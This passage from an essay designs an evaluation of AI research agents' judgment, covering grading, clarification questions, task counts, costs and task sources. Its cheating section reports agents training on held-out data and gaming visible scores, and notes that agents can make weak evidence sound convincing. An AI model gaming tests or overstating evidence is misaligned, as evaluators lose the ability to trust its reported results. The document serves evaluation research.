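AI graders cost less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asks agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra graded 135 of these follow-ups, four times each, against pass-or-fail criteria for integrity, completeness and scientific merit. Of the 135, 21 passed on integrity and none passed on all three.

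To check the grading, *Into the Unknown* compares it with criticisms from human experts. It measures how many of these criticisms the rubric covers and, for those it covers, how often the AI grader agrees with the expert. Coverage matters because an AI grader could apply every criterion correctly and still miss a serious flaw that the rubric omits. Kanke also cites evidence that language models are strongly biased towards approving research proposals. Human experts would therefore have to regrade a sample at every level.

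The evaluator can also compare the agents' reports with human ones. This takes little extra work, because the experts who provided the human times have already written reports. Graders would receive all the reports in the same format, without names. If people's success rates also fell sharply from level 0 to level 3, the fall in the agents' rates might reflect harder tasks or stricter grading rather than a weakness specific to AI.

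The most objective approach is to follow the agent's advice and see what happens. If an agent blames the learning rate for unstable training, the team can change it and check whether the jumps stop. This is practical for small experiments, but repeating a company's largest training run for every report would be too expensive. Results that take years come too late to evaluate a current model. A well-chosen experiment can also have a disappointing result. Kanke's agents had to state in advance what result would count as a success. When sound experiments fell short of that standard, reviewers still found the evidence informative about half the time.

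### Good judgment or a lucky guess?

An agent that picks the right cause for no good reason gets the same result as one that worked it out. To tell them apart, the evaluator can ask the agent to commit to a cause early and then test the options it rejected.

Kanke did this with six models and seven papers. For each paper, an agent proposed five cheap experiments, estimated each one's chance of success and ranked them. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged their value. The agents' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. But Kanke couldn't show that they did better than whichever experiment the agent had written down first. If Kanke had tested only the top-ranked experiments, many good results might have looked like evidence of good selection.

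Evaluators who know the cause of a problem can test an agent on a set of projects that look alike at the start but go wrong for different reasons. For example, the loss might jump in three projects, because of corrupted data in one, a learning rate that is too high in another, and in the third a harmless fault in the software that records the loss. An agent that always blames the learning rate will be right about only one of the three.

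Running the agent again on the same project is less informative, because agents tend to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent, they would have expected about 60%.

An agent may also succeed by guessing what the graders would have done. Graders should therefore accept approaches they wouldn't have chosen. Before they learn how each major choice turned out, they should decide whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. The agent can help by logging its reasons before it sees the results. Those reasons may not be its real ones, but graders can at least check whether the evidence it mentions exists.

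### What if the agent asks for clarification?

An agent may ask a question because it has good judgment or because it wants to avoid using its judgment. Huang and colleagues recorded agents' questions without answering them, then estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if each question had brought the complete instructions. When the instructions left out the goal, this would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they left out a restriction, it would have raised the rate only from zero to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about restrictions.

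Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, did provide answers. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave agents a simulated person who would answer only relevant questions. Their score combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

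An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Given three attempts, the four models solved 86% to 91% of database tasks with full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing.

A test with only vague tasks can reward an agent for asking every time. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also scores whether agents refrain from asking when the instructions are complete. It finds that methods that ask at similar rates can differ greatly in accuracy.

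These scores are designed for missing facts. An evaluation of discretion should have a simulated manager who answers factual questions, such as how many processors are free, but doesn't make the agent's decisions. If the agent asks which method to use and the manager tells it, a level 2 task becomes a level 1 task. The manager could instead respond like the simulated user in *LHAW*, which tells the agent to use its best judgment about anything other than the missing information. The agent could then continue without penalty, and the evaluator would record the question.

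In a second set of runs, the manager could answer any question. Raters would read the exchange and score how much discretion the agent still had, so an agent that succeeded only after learning the method would get credit for level 1 or level 0. Comparing the two sets of runs would show how much help the agent needs.

Some decisions belong to the manager, such as whether to spend a month's budget in a day. A few tasks should include such a decision, and an agent that makes it without asking should fail. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of incomplete instructions for running computer systems, separates agents that took no action into those that asked a question, refused, put off the action or produced no output. An evaluation of discretion should make the same distinction, because a good question and an empty reply both leave a task unfinished.

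The instructions should also describe the manager's availability in the same words at every level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 trials when Pu and colleagues told it that its user was waiting to help, but 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. The help raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one.

### How many tasks would it need?

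Since repeated runs add little, a cautious calculation counts each version of a task only once. The margin of error for *c* is then roughly

2 / √(*N* × 0.2 × 1.25 × 0.76)

where *N* is the number of versions. The 0.2 is a typical value of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when an agent succeeds about half the time. The variance of levels 0 to 3 is 1.25. The 0.76 is the share of that variance which human time doesn't predict, if each level adds one doubling and lengths otherwise vary by about two.

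| Underlying tasks | Versions | Margin of error for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | ±0.5 |
| 60 | 240 | ±0.3 |
| 240 | 960 | ±0.15 |

Twenty tasks would be enough to detect an effect as large as 0.9. To conclude that length alone suffices, the evaluator would need to rule out much smaller effects. With 60 tasks and an estimate of zero, the upper limit on the effect would be 0.3, which is still equivalent to half a doubling of task length per level of discretion. The real margins of error would be wider, since discretion probably matters more in some tasks than in others. By comparison, METR's 2026 suite had 228 tasks, and TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, has eight.

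The tasks must also suit the agents' abilities. If agents pass every version of a task or fail every version, the results provide no information about *c*. METR found that its results became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model as agents approached the limits of its task suite.

Human timings would be the largest expense. Timing four experts on each of four versions of 60 tasks would require 960 attempts. At an average of 12 hours each and $100 an hour, they would cost about $1.15 million. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each of their tasks, which would add 1,800 hours for 60 tasks, not including the time to write the extra versions. Limiting the suite to tasks under eight hours would save most of this money, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for the long projects that matter most for automating research.

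### Cheating and training on the test

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating in every run, then checked its findings by hand. In a third of the submissions they rejected, the agent had trained on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, but agents may behave differently on a new kind of task.

Hidden tests help where a numerical score exists. AutoResearchExam, a benchmark from Bespoke Labs, shows agents one score while they work and grades them on another, hidden score. An agent that has only learned to raise the visible score will do badly on the hidden one. In open-ended work, an agent can also make weak evidence sound convincing, so graders should be able to rerun the main experiments, as Kanke did after deleting the results that came with each one.

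Developers could also train a model on the graders' preferences. When Baig and colleagues published TASTE, a reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic could use it to improve its models' research judgment in general. Baig and colleagues replied that it was unclear how well gains on one such benchmark would carry over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if this were easy. Trinh and colleagues found some evidence that such gains can carry over when they trained a fairly small model to ask better questions and the improvement transferred between database and software tasks.

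A higher score after training could therefore reflect better judgment or familiarity with the test. To tell which, the evaluator should keep some tasks private, as Trinh and colleagues did with 100 of their 300, and regularly add new ones with different writers and graders. If a model's score drops sharply on the new tasks, it has probably learned the habits of the old graders. Independent raters should also score how much discretion the new tasks demand, because a company that wrote its own tasks could make routine work sound open-ended.

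### Where could the tasks come from?

Several existing benchmarks cover parts of the range. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 topics from machine-learning workshops, and many of these topics could serve as level 3 problems. Each of the 100 tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives the agent an open scientific question and lets it choose the method, as at level 2. *ARE-bench* (2026) uses requests from researchers' real working sessions and has 1,173 checklist items for stages from surveying the literature to writing up. It would be a good source of assignments for testing the raters.

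*ResearchGym* (2026) divides AI research projects into sub-tasks, which could help with writing the more specified versions of a task. But its projects may be too hard for some agents, because the agent it tested beat the existing baseline on the main sub-task in only one of 15 runs.

The benchmark in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) already sorts its 82 tasks into four levels, from well-defined work under human guidance to open-ended problems that the agent must define for itself. But each task appears at only one level, so agents might do worse at the higher levels because the subjects are harder rather than because the tasks demand more discretion. An evaluator could fix this by rewriting each task for the other three levels and timing people on all four versions.

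Public benchmarks are suitable for a pilot study, but their tasks, or the papers those tasks are based on, may be in the models' training data. Unpublished research, which Kirgis and colleagues used, is a better source for the main test. The researchers know which decisions they faced and which alternatives they rejected, so they could write all four versions themselves. The evaluator would have to find dozens of willing research teams and finish testing before the teams published their papers.
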